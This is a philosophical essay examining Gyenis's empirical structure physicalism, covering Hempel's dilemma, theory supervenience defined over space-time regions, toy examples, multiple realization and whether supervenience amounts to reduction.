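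Their first objection to The Device also conflates whether you are in pain with whether your state is of the same kind as an octopus's. The Device served only to group A with B. On Lewis's and Kim's view, your state is human pain because of a physical aspect it shares with other people's pains, and the octopus's state is octopus pain because of a different physical aspect. Neither kind of pain needs an observer or has a non-physical ingredient. Hemmo and Shenker could accept this, since each kind of pain would then be a single physical aspect. Their case for dualism requires that the human and the octopus feel exactly the same pain and that they share no relevant physical aspect, and no experiment has established either claim.

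## Empirical structure physicalism, 2025: physics as the theory that distinguishes more

Hemmo and Shenker and their critics argued over whether pain is a physical aspect of a creature without settling what makes an aspect physical. If physics decides, we have to say which physics we mean, because physicists revise their theories, and every choice causes trouble. Philosophers call this problem Hempel's dilemma, after Carl Hempel. Gyenis tries to avoid it by changing what physicalism claims about physics and the other sciences.

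### Hempel's dilemma

Suppose that when physicalists say that everything is or depends on the physical, they mean by "physical" whatever physics describes.

- With current physics, the claim is very likely false. Physicists have no theory of everything, and their successors will probably introduce things that current theories neither mention nor account for.
- With future physics, nobody knows what the claim amounts to. Future physicists might even count minds among the basic ingredients of the world, and "everything is physical" would then be true in a way that physicalists now mean to rule out.
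- With an ideal physics, which accounts for everything by definition, the claim is trivially true.

Hempel was attacking a claim about language. Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap, members of the Vienna Circle, introduced the word "physicalism" in the 1930s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001), philosophers often credit them with the thesis that every statement has the same meaning as some statement of physics. Hempel asked which physics was supposed to supply the language. In the 1990s Tim Crane, D. H. Mellor and Melnyk discussed the same question as a problem for claims about what exists.

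Smart, Lewis and Melnyk replied that current physics is complete in the respects that matter, or that it is at least rational to think so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this ties the meaning of "physical" to whichever theory is true. Medieval physicists explained an arrow's flight by its impetus. They were wrong, but if they had been right, impetus would have been a physical property and physicalism could still have been true. Other philosophers define the physical as whatever is not mental. That definition would wrongly count the vitalists' life force as physical, when it would be neither mental nor physical. *The Formulation of Physicalism and Its Challenges* (Vahedi 2026) relies on our common-sense grasp of the physical instead of a definition.

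Firt, Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *Hempel's Dilemma*, argue that dualists face the same problem, because it affects any revisable theory that explains our experience by an underlying structure. This is some comfort to physicalists, but they still need to say what their own claim means.

Gyenis keeps the reference to theories of physics and gives up the claim about what exists. A further reason for this is that even a successful theory doesn't settle what exists. Physicists agree on how to use quantum mechanics, yet its many interpretations differ on what the world contains. Physicists can more easily show that a theory fits what they observe in a certain place for a certain time.

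### Describing a region

Gyenis uses "history-description" for any account of how things go in some part of the world for some time. In Newtonian physics it might be a solution of the equations of motion, and in psychology a statement that a patient is in pain from noon until 12:05. For his purposes, a theory can be either a set of sentences, as Nagel thought, or a set of models, as Bickle proposed.

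A space-time region is a place over a stretch of time, such as an office this morning. A history-description h is empirically adequate to a region R according to a theory T if it meets three conditions.

1. T allows h to represent certain observable aspects of what happens and to leave out others.
2. We can take h to describe what happens throughout R and nowhere else.
3. What h implies about the observable quantities matches the measurement reports from R as closely as T requires.

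Bas van Fraassen, from whom Gyenis adapts the idea, called a theory empirically adequate if it has a model that fits the reports of all observable phenomena. No current theory of physics would pass that test. Gyenis's conditions allow for idealization and approximation, apply to one region at a time, and don't require h to be right about anything unobservable.

Newtonian physicists can describe ten years of the solar system's motion by representing the sun and the earth as two point particles, by adding the other planets, or by treating them all as solid spheres. All of these descriptions fit to the precision of nineteenth-century astronomy. None of them fits over a million years, because Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, which adds up to about 120 degrees. Physicists can't avoid this mismatch by leaving out Mercury's position, because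 Newtonian physics doesn't permit that omission.

The empirical content of R according to T is the set of T's history-descriptions that are empirically adequate to R. Writing H(T) for all the history-descriptions of T,

E(T, R) = {h ∈ H(T) : h is empirically adequate to R according to T}

If this set is empty, R lies outside the domain in which T works, as the million-year region does for Newton's theory. If it contains everything in H(T), nothing that happens in R could count against T. T is informative about R when the set contains some but not all of H(T).

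### Sorting regions into groups

Two regions belong to the same group under a theory T if T assigns them the same empirical content. The empirical structure of T is the sorting of all actual regions into these groups. Regions that T does not adequately describe have empty content, so they all go into one group. Newton's theory adequately describes neither a million years of the solar system nor regions far smaller than an atom, so it groups them together.

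Now let T be thermodynamics, say, and T′ the theory of molecules. Theory supervenience is a relation between their two sortings, which Gyenis states in three equivalent ways:

- (i) For all regions R₁ and R₂, if E(T, R₁) ≠ E(T, R₂), then E(T′, R₁) ≠ E(T′, R₂).
- (ii) No two regions differ in content according to T while having the same content according to T′.
- (iii) Every group of T′ lies wholly inside a group of T.

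Statement (ii) is the claim that (i) has no counterexamples, so the two are equivalent. Both are also equivalent to (iii). If a group of T′ overlapped two groups of T, we could pick one region from each overlap, and these regions would be alike according to T′ but different according to T, contradicting (ii). Conversely, any two regions that violate (ii) lie in one group of T′ but in two groups of T, contradicting (iii).

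When the conditions hold, T supervenes on T′, and T′ refines the empirical structure of T. Gyenis also says that T′ makes T empirically dispensable, since anyone with T′ could tell apart every pair of regions that T tells apart. If T′ also distinguishes pairs that T does not, T strongly supervenes on T′.

The relation compares only differences. T′ doesn't need a term for anything in T, and its description of any single region doesn't need to match T's. Nagel's bridge laws and Butterfield's definitions have no counterpart here.

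No single theory of physics covers everything, so Gyenis extends the relation to collections. A collection {Tᵢ} supervenes on a collection {T′ⱼ} if, for all regions R₁ and R₂,

if E(Tᵢ, R₁) ≠ E(Tᵢ, R₂) for some i, then E(T′ⱼ, R₁) ≠ E(T′ⱼ, R₂) for some j.

He uses "physics" at a given time to mean all the theories of physics that are generally accepted then. General relativity can contribute the distinctions between very large regions, and quantum mechanics those between very small ones.

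### Sixteen boxes

A small invented example shows how the relation works. Each of sixteen boxes holds three molecules that we can tell apart, and the molecules share either two or three indivisible units of energy. There is one box for each possible way of distributing the energy, and we observe the boxes too briefly for any energy to pass between molecules.

| Total energy | How the molecules share it | Boxes |
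|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 2+0+0 (3 ways), 1+1+0 (3 ways) | 6 |
| 3 units | 3+0+0 (3 ways), 2+1+0 (6 ways), 1+1+1 (1 way) | 10 |

A heat theory that registers only total energy sorts the boxes into two groups, of 6 and 10. A molecular theory that registers the energy of each molecule sorts them into 16 groups of one. Each of these lies inside one of the two larger groups, so the heat theory supervenes on the molecular theory. Counting pairs gives the same result, since the molecular theory distinguishes all 120 pairs of boxes, including the 6 × 10 = 60 that the heat theory distinguishes. The molecular theory does not supervene on the heat theory, because the heat theory does not distinguish 2+0+0 from 1+1+0.

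A rest theory counts only the molecules that have no energy. It sorts the boxes into three groups: 6 with two molecules at rest, 9 with one, and 1 with none. It doesn't distinguish 2+0+0 from 3+0+0, but the heat theory does, so neither theory supervenes on the other.

Together, the heat theory and the rest theory sort the boxes into five groups, of 3, 3, 3, 6 and 1. A theory that records which energies occur in a box, but not which molecule has which, makes the same five groups, one for each pattern in the table. It therefore supervenes on the heat theory and the rest theory as a collection, though not on either alone. Similarly, psychology could supervene on current physics even if it supervened on no single theory in physics.

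### Current and future physics

Gyenis uses the relation to state four theses, in which "special sciences" includes any theory with some empirical content, even our everyday talk of beliefs and pains.

- **Currentist empirical structure physicalism:** the current special sciences supervene on current physics.
- **Future empirical structure realism:** current physics supervenes on future physics.
- **Futurist empirical structure physicalism:** the current special sciences supervene on future physics.
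- **Empirical structure physicalism:** the current special sciences supervene on both current and future physics.

The futurist thesis follows from the two above it because supervenience is transitive. If psychologists can distinguish two regions, the currentist thesis implies that current physicists can too. Future empirical structure realism then implies that future physicists can as well.

This gives an answer to Hempel's dilemma. Current physics is incomplete, but an incomplete theory can still draw a distinction wherever psychologists draw one. We don't know what future physics will contain, but we can expect it to keep the distinctions physicists can already draw. If future physicists adopt mental terms, those terms will be like pressure and temperature, which physicists still use although statistical mechanics already draws every distinction that thermodynamics draws.

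One objection is that current physics may already need minds. Some physicists, notably Eugene Wigner, speculated that a conscious observer gives a quantum measurement its definite result. Gyenis replies that other versions of quantum mechanics don't need observers. In Bohmian mechanics, for instance, particles have definite positions whether or not anyone looks. Since it makes the same predictions as a version with minds, it distinguishes the same regions, so physics can draw all of those distinctions without including minds.

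### The record of past physics

Gyenis supports future empirical structure realism by induction. He holds that later physics has so far kept the distinctions that earlier physics drew, so we can expect it to go on doing so. The standard example is the step from Newton to Einstein, where if Newton's theory successfully distinguishes two ten-year stretches of planetary motion, general relativity does too.

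Philosophers of science know a more pessimistic induction. Past theories repeatedly posited things that later scientists dropped, so we should expect the same of ours. The two inductions are compatible. Ptolemy's followers used epicycles, circles whose centres move on other circles, to describe the nights on which Mars seems to reverse its course. Modern astronomers have dropped epicycles but can still tell those nights from the others.

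The induction would be weaker if physicists had sometimes lost an empirical success when they changed theories. Such losses are called Kuhn losses, after the historian Thomas Kuhn, and historians dispute whether there have been any. Gyenis says that in the supposed cases he knows of, physicists either lost an explanation but no predictions, or kept the equation in question when the theory around it changed, as they did with Poiseuille's equation for the flow of a liquid through a pipe.

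N-rays are a different sort of case. In the early twentieth century, René Blondlot believed that he had discovered these rays and could tell when they were present. A visiting physicist showed that his apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters took ordinary precautions against bias. No distinction was lost, because Blondlot had never been able to draw it. A defender of the induction cannot dismiss just any awkward case in this way, because elementary statistics can show, independently of the theories in question, whether an experimenter really tells two situations apart.

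The historical premise still needs more evidence, since Gyenis offers only brief remarks about its plausibility. It is also easier to satisfy than it looks, because "physics" means everything that physicists accept at the time. Physicists seldom discard a theory that still works for some purpose, so the collection mostly grows. Gyenis treats this as a fact about the profession, and thinks physicists would be unlikely to discard a theory if they would lose the ability to tell some situations apart. He is probably right, which makes the claim about future physics rather safe, but for the same reason we learn little from it about what future theories will be like.

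### Two rooms

Gyenis gives a separate argument for the other premise, that the current special sciences supervene on current physics. It adapts Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour inside a black-and-white room. Jackson argued that Mary learns something new when she first sees red, and concluded that physics leaves out some facts.

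In the new version, two women are in separate, isolated rooms. Both know all of the current physics of red, but neither has ever seen red. For ten minutes, every measurement that current physicists accept gives the same results in both rooms. A beep sounds in each room after five minutes. Could one woman then experience red for a while and the other not?

If psychologists can detect the difference, they must have some method for doing so. Suppose that after eight minutes a loudspeaker asks each woman whether her knowledge of red has changed since the beep. If one says yes and the other no, their voices move the air differently, and the rooms are no longer physically the same. Gyenis generalizes that no method of measurement in the current special sciences gives different outcomes without some difference that physicists could also register. Ticks on a questionnaire, reaction times and brain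 scans are all physical records.

It makes no difference if nobody asks the question. The rooms count as psychologically the same only if any question we might have asked would have got the same answer in both. But if we count the answers a psychologist would have heard, we should also count the sounds a physicist's microphone would have picked up.

This argument is convincing as far as it goes, and it doesn't assume that only physical causes have physical effects. However, it relies on psychologists making physical records, and so do people who study things that physicalists reject. Suppose that some clairvoyants really could name hidden cards. Their correct answers would also be sounds in the air, and physicists could distinguish them from wrong answers even if no physical theory could explain them. Physicalists would normally count that as a serious problem for their view, but empirical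 structure physicalism would be compatible with it, because the thesis only requires physicists to register the differences that other scientists find, whether or not they can explain them.

Empirical structure physicalism is also compatible with dualism. Gyenis considers a dualist who says that a mental entity exists in one room and not in another, although the rooms contain exactly the same physical entities. If empirical structure physicalism is true, the rooms also have the same content according to psychology, so no psychological evidence supports the dualist's claim. Gyenis thinks we should have low confidence in any such unsupported difference, a principle he calls "Occam's Contrastive Razor". Smart used Gosse's fossils to argue similarly for the simpler view.

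The principle does not count against dualists who accept supervenience because they believe strict laws link brain states to experiences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), almost everyone, including a follower of Descartes, accepts some version of mental supervenience. Many philosophers would therefore hesitate to call the thesis physicalism, because they see physicalism as a form of monism, on which all concrete things belong to one fundamental type. *Physicalism, supervenience, and monism* defends this conception. Gyenis does not worry much about the label. He points out that the physicalism of Neurath and Carnap wasn't a theory of what exists either, and he checks his thesis against twenty requirements drawn largely from other philosophers' lists. He finds that it clearly meets eighteen, and he discusses the other two, its relation to dualism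 and its compatibility with multiple realization, separately.

### When no two regions are alike

One of the twenty requirements is that the thesis should not be trivially true, which is harder to meet than it appears. The molecular theory put each of the sixteen boxes in a group of its own. All 10,480,142,147 ways of sorting the boxes into groups supervene on that theory, because a group of one box cannot be split. One of these sortings belongs to a theory on which boxes 3, 7 and 12 have souls and the others don't, and that theory supervenes on the molecular theory just as the heat theory does.

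This changes if we add a seventeenth box with the same arrangement as box 3. A theory that assigns a soul to box 3 but not to box 17 then fails to supervene, because the molecular theory doesn't distinguish those boxes. The relation constrains a theory only where there are physical duplicates.

It is very unlikely that the actual world contains duplicates of anything the size of a room. A litre of helium at room temperature and atmospheric pressure has an entropy of about 5 joules per kelvin, so the number of microscopic arrangements open to it has more than 10²³ digits. The observable universe has space for fewer than 10⁸⁴ litres, a number with only 84 digits. We should therefore expect that no two litres of helium anywhere match in every particle, and rooms with people in them differ far more obviously. Gyenis himself holds that two boxes of gas have different contents according to statistical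 mechanics if their particles move differently.

If no two regions that interest psychologists are physically alike, current physics automatically refines psychology, along with astrology and any dualist theory of souls. The special sciences would then just happen to supervene on physics, as being served supervened on wearing a hat in the world with a single queue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supervenience normally requires that exceptions be impossible, not just absent.

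The thesis would still have some content. Physics does not distinguish between regions that no physical theory fits at all, so the thesis would be false if biologists could distinguish two such regions. It therefore implies that some physical theory is adequate almost everywhere the special sciences draw distinctions. But this is a weak requirement, because a physical theory can be adequate while leaving a great deal out.

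Gyenis could reply that empirical adequacy is only approximate, so regions can match without matching in every particle. Whether this helps depends on how the approximation works. Suppose one room is at 20.0°C, another is at 20.1°C, and a description of the temperature may be off by up to half a degree. Descriptions from 19.5 to 20.5 then fit the first room, and descriptions from 19.6 to 20.6 fit the second. The description "19.55 degrees" fits only the first room, so the two contents differ and the tolerance doesn't group the rooms together. The contents coincide only if the descriptions or the measurement reports are themselves coarse, for example if they give whole degrees, so that both rooms count as 20.

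With coarse reports, the thesis makes a claim that could be false. Two brains might differ too slightly for physicists' instruments to detect and still belong to people in different states of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that small physical differences may be accompanied by large mental ones. The argument about the two rooms answers this worry rather well, since the difference between "yes" and "no" is easy to record even if the brain difference that led to it is not. Coarse reports make matches possible, but matches are still rare, because physicists have many instruments and no two actual people sit, breathe and move so similarly for ten minutes that all the instruments give the same readings.

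### The surroundings of a region

Other objections concern regions that are alike inside but have different surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a perfect forger who copies El Greco's *View of Toledo* down to the last molecule. Physicists would find no difference between a region that contains only the original for an hour and one that contains only the copy, but an art historian would call one an El Greco and the other a forgery, and an auctioneer would value them differently. A forged dollar bill caused the same difficulty for Hemmo and Shenker's account of money.

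Some mental states seem to depend on surroundings too. Putnam imagined a distant planet just like ours, except that its lakes and rivers contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. A person there could match someone here in every nerve cell and yet think about that liquid when the person here thinks about water. Many philosophers conclude that what we think about doesn't supervene on our brains.

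Gyenis's second condition suggests an answer, although he doesn't discuss these cases. A history-description must describe what happens in its region and nowhere else. "This is an El Greco" describes a canvas and also something a painter did centuries earlier, so it doesn't describe only the canvas during a single hour. It can be adequate only to a larger region that includes the painter at work. The corresponding region around the copy contains a forger instead, so physicists can tell the two regions apart.

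This defence is reasonable, and it resembles the usual remedy of comparing whole worlds, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recommends under the name of global supervenience. But on this reading, when economists describe a payment in a shop, their description is adequate only to a region larger than the shop, one that includes the mint and the laws that make the paper money. The larger the regions we compare, the less likely it is that any two of them match physically. If a description needed the whole universe as its region, there would be no other actual region to compare it with.

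The objection from surroundings and the objection from triviality can't both refute the thesis as it stands. The forgery is a counterexample only if two actual regions are exactly alike inside, and no forger has ever made a copy that exact. If there are no such regions, the thesis survives the forgery because it is nearly trivial. If we strengthen the thesis to cover possible regions, we have to answer the objection that a perfect forgery is possible.

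### Regions that could exist

Gyenis defines everything in terms of the actual world and leaves an extension to possible regions for later work. The extended thesis would be that there could be no two regions that a special science distinguishes and physics doesn't. Terence Horgan proposed a similar thesis in 1982. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, Horgan's regional supervenience has a weak form, which compares regions within each possible world, and a strong form, which also compares regions in different worlds. Gyenis's current version is weaker than either, since it concerns only the actual world.

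The two-room argument already seems to need the extension. Nobody will ever make two rooms that match in every physical measurement for ten minutes, so the argument is about rooms that could exist. If it succeeds, it supports a claim that is nontrivial and stronger than the one Gyenis officially makes.

It is hard to say which regions are possible. One could count a region as possible if it is compatible with the laws of a theory, but Gyenis warns that this risks circularity. For example, a region might be physically just like a hospital ward, except that nobody in it feels any pain. If only the laws of physics matter, a dualist will say that the region is possible, because pain doesn't appear in those laws. If the laws linking brain states to pain matter as well, the region is impossible, but then pain supervenes on the physical only because we chose to include those laws.

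Gyenis prefers the philosopher of science John Norton's notion of possibility, which depends on what the evidence inductively supports. On this notion, the ward without pain would count as impossible because all our evidence links such brains with pain. A dualist who believes in strict laws could agree that the ward is impossible in this sense. Physicalists usually rule out this dualist's view by claiming that the ward is impossible in the strongest sense, whatever the laws of nature are. It is hard to see how inductive evidence could establish that.

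Philosophers seem not to have published a reply to the proposal yet. The extension matters more than the other repairs, because without it the thesis is true of almost any theory someone might invent. The extended thesis is that no two people could differ in any way psychologists can detect unless physicists could detect a difference too.

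## Whether empirical structure physicalism allows multiple realization

Gyenis uses an example about computers to show that his thesis is compatible with multiple realization, then extends the result to pain and consciousness.

### Computers made of planets and of atoms

Gyenis distinguishes a formal concept of a computer from an empirical one. The formal concept belongs to mathematics. A Turing machine, for instance, is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules, and mathematicians can prove theorems about it without asking what it is made of. The empirical concept applies to parts of the world that embody a construction of this kind, and we use theories of physics to identify those parts.

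An ordinary laptop falls under many current theories of physics. Gyenis imagines two machines that are each adequately described by only one. The first has planets for moving parts and occupies a region of spacetime as large as the solar system over a million years, a scale at which Newton's theory fails, so the only adequate theory is general relativity. The second has tiny configurations of atoms for moving parts, and the only adequate theory is quantum mechanics. He then argues roughly as follows.

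1. If we want to know what kinds of physical things exist, we have to rely on our best current theories of physics.
2. No single current theory adequately describes both machines.
3. So, as far as current physics goes, they are different kinds of physical thing.
4. Both are computers, because the formal structures of the two theories share the same formal concept of a computer.
5. Empirical structure physicalism can still be true, because it requires only that physicists can draw a distinction wherever computer scientists draw one.

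He concludes that the thesis is compatible with multiple realization in an "exotic sense". He adds that the same would apply to pain, since "pain" can also stand for a purely functional concept or for a description of creatures with bodies. Neither machine exists, but an imaginary case is enough to show that two claims are compatible.

The example is partly a reply to Hemmo and Shenker. Gyenis mentions their microstate of the universe as the sort of description that current physicists cannot give for both very large and very small regions.

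### "At least one" theory

Gyenis explains the compatibility by saying that the thesis does not require the special sciences to supervene on every accepted theory of physics, "only that they supervene on at least one of them". This differs from his definition, under which the quoted claim is false of his own example.

Suppose region A contains the planetary computer, B contains planets that compute nothing, C contains the atomic computer, and D contains atoms that compute nothing. Suppose also that computer scientists record only whether a region contains a computer.

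| Theory | How it sorts the regions |
|---|---|
| Computer science | A and C together, B and D together |
| General relativity | A alone, B alone, C and D together |
| Quantum mechanics | C alone, D alone, A and B together |
| General relativity and quantum mechanics jointly | each region alone |

General relativity does not adequately describe C or D, so both have empty content and belong to the same group. Computer scientists distinguish C from D, so computer science does not supervene on general relativity. It does not supervene on quantum mechanics either, because quantum mechanics does not separate A from B, which computer scientists also distinguish. But it does supervene on the two theories as a collection. Under the definition for collections, each pair that computer scientists distinguish must be separated by some theory of physics, which can be a different theory for each pair.

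Van Benthem (2026) explains in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* that logicians who study questions use the same relation. They treat a question as a way of sorting possible states by which answer is true in them. Several questions together determine the answer to another if any two states that agree on all of those questions also agree on the other one. Here general relativity and quantum mechanics jointly determine whether a region contains a computer, though neither does alone.

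Gyenis also writes that the planetary computers "only supervene on General Relativity", although he defined supervenience as a relation between theories, not between machines and theories. He presumably means that only general relativity distinguishes a region with such a machine from a similar region without one. With that correction, the example is consistent with his definition.

### One theory for planets and atoms

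A current theory may cover both machines. Wallace (2021), in *Quantum Gravity at Low Energies*, argues that physicists already have a satisfactory quantum theory of gravity, obtained by applying modern methods from quantum field theory to general relativity. The theory breaks down near the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, but an atom is roughly 10²⁵ times that size.

Wallace supports this with objects that neither theory explains alone. In a white dwarf, the remnant of a star like the sun, gravity squeezes the electrons together. The electrons resist because a quantum rule, the exclusion principle, prevents them from sharing a state. Astrophysicists calculate the star's structure from both effects and check the result against observations. For neutron stars, which are denser, the calculation needs general relativity instead of Newton's account of gravity. *The effective field theory treatment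 of quantum gravity* (2012) also concludes that general relativity and quantum mechanics "go together fine at ordinary scales".

If this is right, one current theory covers both of Gyenis's machines. He could reply that nobody would calculate the motion of planets from a quantum theory of gravity. But Wallace recovers the classical description of gravity as an approximation within that theory, and empirical content does not depend on whether anyone does the calculation. To repair the example, Gyenis would need a computer that some accepted theory describes but this one does not. A computer near the Planck length would not serve as an example, because no accepted theory describes it.

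Gyenis discusses a computer of that sort. If physicists find a theory of quantum gravity that works everywhere, a future computer science might recognize a "quantum gravitational computer". He expects it to supervene on the physics of its time, because physicists would have the new theory too.

Gyenis thinks it is an open question whether physicists will ever find one fundamental theory. If they do, his thesis would be unaffected, but he could no longer argue that the planetary and atomic computers are different kinds because no theory covers both. It would be strange if the discovery made them the same kind, since it would not make the machines any more alike. Physicists might still use the new theory to classify them as different kinds, as chemists classify jadeite and nephrite differently within one chemistry. But then the difference between the kinds would not depend on gaps in physics.

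The argument also doesn't cover the cases that started the debate. Human beings and octopuses fall under the same theories of physics, as do Block's two machines for telling odd from even, one made of gears and one of circuits. For pain to be multiply realized in the exotic sense, we would need something like a creature with planets for nerve cells and another the size of a few atoms.

### Mental kinds as unions of physical groups

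A simpler argument that Gyenis does not use follows from his definitions and needs no strange machines or gaps in physics. Two regions belong to the same physical group if every accepted theory of physics assigns them the same content. If psychology supervenes on physics, then for any psychological description, such as "someone here is in pain", the set of all regions it fits consists of whole physical groups.

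1. Let R be a region that the description fits, and let R′ be any region in the same physical group.
2. Every theory of physics assigns R and R′ the same content, so by supervenience psychology does too.
3. The description belongs to the psychological content of R. It therefore belongs to that of R′, which means that it fits R′.
4. So the collection includes the entire physical group of each of its members, and it is the union of those groups.

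The converse also holds. If two regions differ in psychological content, some psychological description fits one and not the other. If the regions it fits form a union of physical groups, the two regions must be in different groups and so differ physically. Psychology therefore supervenes on physics exactly when the regions that each psychological description fits form a union of physical groups.

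A mental kind that covers several descriptions, such as "a stabbing pain" and "a dull pain", is a union of unions of groups, so it still consists of whole groups. The proof holds for any number of groups, including infinitely many.

Seven regions make a small example. We stipulate that the machine can feel pain.

| Region | Contents | Pain | Physical group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a human with a burned hand | yes | a |
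| 2 | another human, physically just like the one in region 1 | yes | a |
| 3 | an octopus with an injured arm | yes | b |
| 4 | a damaged machine | yes | c |
| 5 | a human asleep | no | d |
| 6 | an octopus at rest | no | e |
| 7 | an undamaged machine | no | f |

Pain here is the union of groups a, b and c. A psychology that records only pain distinguishes the regions in 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. Physics distinguishes the regions in 20 of the 21 pairs, including all 12 of these; the only exception is the pair of regions 1 and 2. So the supervenience condition is met even though pain has three quite different physical realizers.

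The condition would fail if the sleeping human in region 5 were physically like the humans in regions 1 and 2. Group a would then include regions with pain and a region without it. So the thesis allows one mental kind to include any number of physical groups, but each group must be entirely inside the kind or entirely outside it.

There are 2⁷ = 128 ways of marking the seven regions as containing pain or not. Supervenience excludes those that mark regions 1 and 2 differently, because these regions match physically, which leaves 2⁶ = 64. If they did not match, supervenience would allow all 128, for the same reason that the thesis is nearly trivial in a world without duplicates.

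List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, reaches a similar result in a more general setting. On one of his definitions, a level of description is a way of sorting possible worlds into groups, and one level is higher than another if its sorting is strictly coarser. The idea goes back to Lewis (1988), who held that one subject matter includes another if it draws all of the other's distinctions. Gyenis's relation is much the same, but it compares regions of the actual world. List thinks multiple realizability should not be part of the definition of supervenience, because each higher-level world may correspond to only one lower-level world.

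### Differences that do not matter

In Gyenis's strong version of the thesis, physics also distinguishes some regions that psychology does not, so at least one psychological group must contain two or more physical groups. Fodor observed that reduction is supposed to be asymmetric, so that physics comes out as the basic science. In Gyenis's account, the asymmetry comes from having several physical groups within one psychological group.

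Multiple realization looks inevitable here only because the standard for it is so low. Gyenis's example of a physical difference that has no counterpart in any special science is a single ammonium molecule. If the air in region 2 contains one such molecule and the air in region 1 contains none, group a splits in two. Human pain then falls into two physical groups, although the molecule has nothing to do with pain.

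Two regions that differ only in ways irrelevant to pain do not realize pain in two ways, just as two colours of corkscrew are not two ways of realizing a corkscrew. Physicists who sort regions by content record that two regions differ, but not whether the difference matters to pain. Empirical structure physicalism therefore allows multiple realization but does not help us find it.

### What type identity would add

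The identity theory requires a physical property that is present in regions 1 to 4 and absent from regions 5 to 7. It doesn't require all pains to be in one physical group, because a stray molecule would then refute the theory. Suppose physicists measure some quantity in each region and could get either of two sets of results.

| Region | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
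| Pain | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Quantity, case one | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Quantity, case two | 8 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

In case one, pain occurs exactly where the quantity is above 5. The identity theorist has a candidate for what pain is, much as physicists found that a gas at a given temperature always has a certain mean kinetic energy. In case two, pain occurs at 8, 5 and 2 and is absent at 7, 3 and 1. We can still write down the list "8 or 5 or 2", but no range of values includes all the pains and nothing else.

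Suppose physicists measure only the quantity. They then sort the regions into the same six groups in both cases, so physics has the same empirical structure in both. Empirical structure physicalism is true in both, so its truth does not settle which case we are in. Even in case one, an identity theorist would also have to show that the match holds for other regions, including possible ones, and that it is an identity rather than a correlation like that between the tides and the moon.

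Empirical structure physicalism is compatible with multiple realization because it is neutral between multiple realization and type identity. Gyenis claims only compatibility, so this neutrality is no objection to his argument. But a thesis that is true whichever side is right can't settle the dispute between Putnam and the identity theorists.

### Whether theory supervenience is reduction

The union of the pain groups is the sort of physical predicate that Fodor granted his econophysicist. For reduction, Fodor also required a physical kind and a lawful match, but Gyenis's thesis requires neither. A non-reductive physicalist can therefore accept the thesis without giving anything up, and Fodor could have accepted it in 1974.

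Gyenis nevertheless introduces theory supervenience as a "new reductive relationship between theories", for three reasons. First, he thinks Hempel's dilemma threatens every precise account of how the special sciences reduce to physics, whether the account is about languages or about what exists. He offers the relation between empirical structures to replace both kinds of account, so it is also an account of reduction. Second, his main examples are standard cases of reduction, since he argues that thermodynamics supervenes on statistical mechanics and Newton's theory of gravitation on general relativity. Third, he holds that psychology is "empirically dispensable" if it supervenes on physics.

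The examples are weak evidence, because people call the thermodynamic case a reduction because of derivations like that of the gas law, and supervenience comes with the derivation.

List proves this for reductions that work by translation. Suppose we can translate every sentence of psychology into an equivalent sentence of physics, in a way that preserves negation and consistency. Take any possible world as physics describes it, and collect the psychological sentences whose translations are true there. For each psychological sentence, the collection contains either it or its negation. The collection is also consistent, so it describes exactly one psychological world, which the physical world therefore fixes.

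Theory supervenience does not always imply reduction, and Tarski's result about arithmetical truth is one counterexample. Theory supervenience is therefore better described as a consequence of reduction than as a kind of reduction.

The claim that psychology is dispensable also needs a qualification, since it holds for telling regions apart but not for finding out which of them contain pain. A physicist who has sorted the seven regions into six groups but has never heard of pain knows that region 3 differs from region 6, but not that only one of them contains pain. Her sorting fits all 64 permitted ways of marking regions as containing pain or not. She could use bridge laws to find the correct one, but the thesis does not include any.

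Van Benthem describes supervenience as a functional dependence, in which a function assigns a higher-level value to each group of lower-level states. In the example, the function assigns "pain" to groups a, b and c and "no pain" to the others. A stronger claim is that a single formula can express this function across many cases, as Beth's theorem guarantees under its conditions. Even then, the formula may be too unwieldy for people to use. Van Benthem suggests that an explicit reduction "only hurts and constrains us" if somebody can grasp the dependence and work with it. Gyenis makes only the weakest of these claims, that the function exists.

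In a footnote he admits that a more informative relation is available if we add details about how the formal structures of the special sciences relate to those of physics. For the causal claims of the sciences, he recommends starting with an account he published with three co-authors in 2021. But he warns that any such addition risks bringing back Hempel's dilemma, presumably because the formal structure of future physics is as unknown as its list of what exists.

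This trade-off is the best defence of the thesis, because future physicists are unlikely to overturn a claim that commits them to so little. But it is not a reason to call the relation a reduction. Even among liberal accounts of reduction, Butterfield's requires deduction and Oppenheim and Putnam's requires explanation, and theory supervenience guarantees neither.

### What makes the physical groups one kind

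Hemmo and Shenker would ask why pain consists of groups a, b and c rather than, for instance, a, b and f. Both unions are compatible with supervenience, so the thesis alone does not explain why pain consists of one rather than the other.

Gyenis's definition of empirical adequacy relies on measurement reports, which suggests that measurement could give a reason to group regions 1 to 4 together. They would belong together because psychologists who examined them would get the results expected when someone is in pain.

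Hemmo and Shenker object that The Device would make your pain depend on somebody examining you. That objection does not apply to Gyenis's example of the two rooms, because what matters there is how each woman would answer if asked, and that is settled before anyone asks. But each woman's readiness to give certain answers depends on her physical state. If an octopus had the same readiness, Shenker would say that the two share a physical property, and the case would no longer count as genuine multiple realization.

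An octopus can't answer questions, so psychologists would have to watch its behavior, such as whether it guards an injured arm. If we ask why guarding an arm and saying "it hurts" are both signs of pain, the likely reply is that psychologists have a theory that connects them. Hemmo and Shenker argue that if a kind is just a list of its members, something outside the members must have drawn up the list, and they call this an "enumerator". Psychologists could be the enumerators, and they are physical, so dualism doesn't follow. But then being one kind is partly a fact about psychologists, whereas a functionalist wants the likeness to be independent of anyone's theory.

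The computer example suggests a functional answer instead. According to Gyenis, the planetary computer and the atomic one are connected because the same formal concept appears in both theories. Pain might similarly be a pattern of causes and effects that humans, octopuses and machines share, whether or not any psychologist has identified it.

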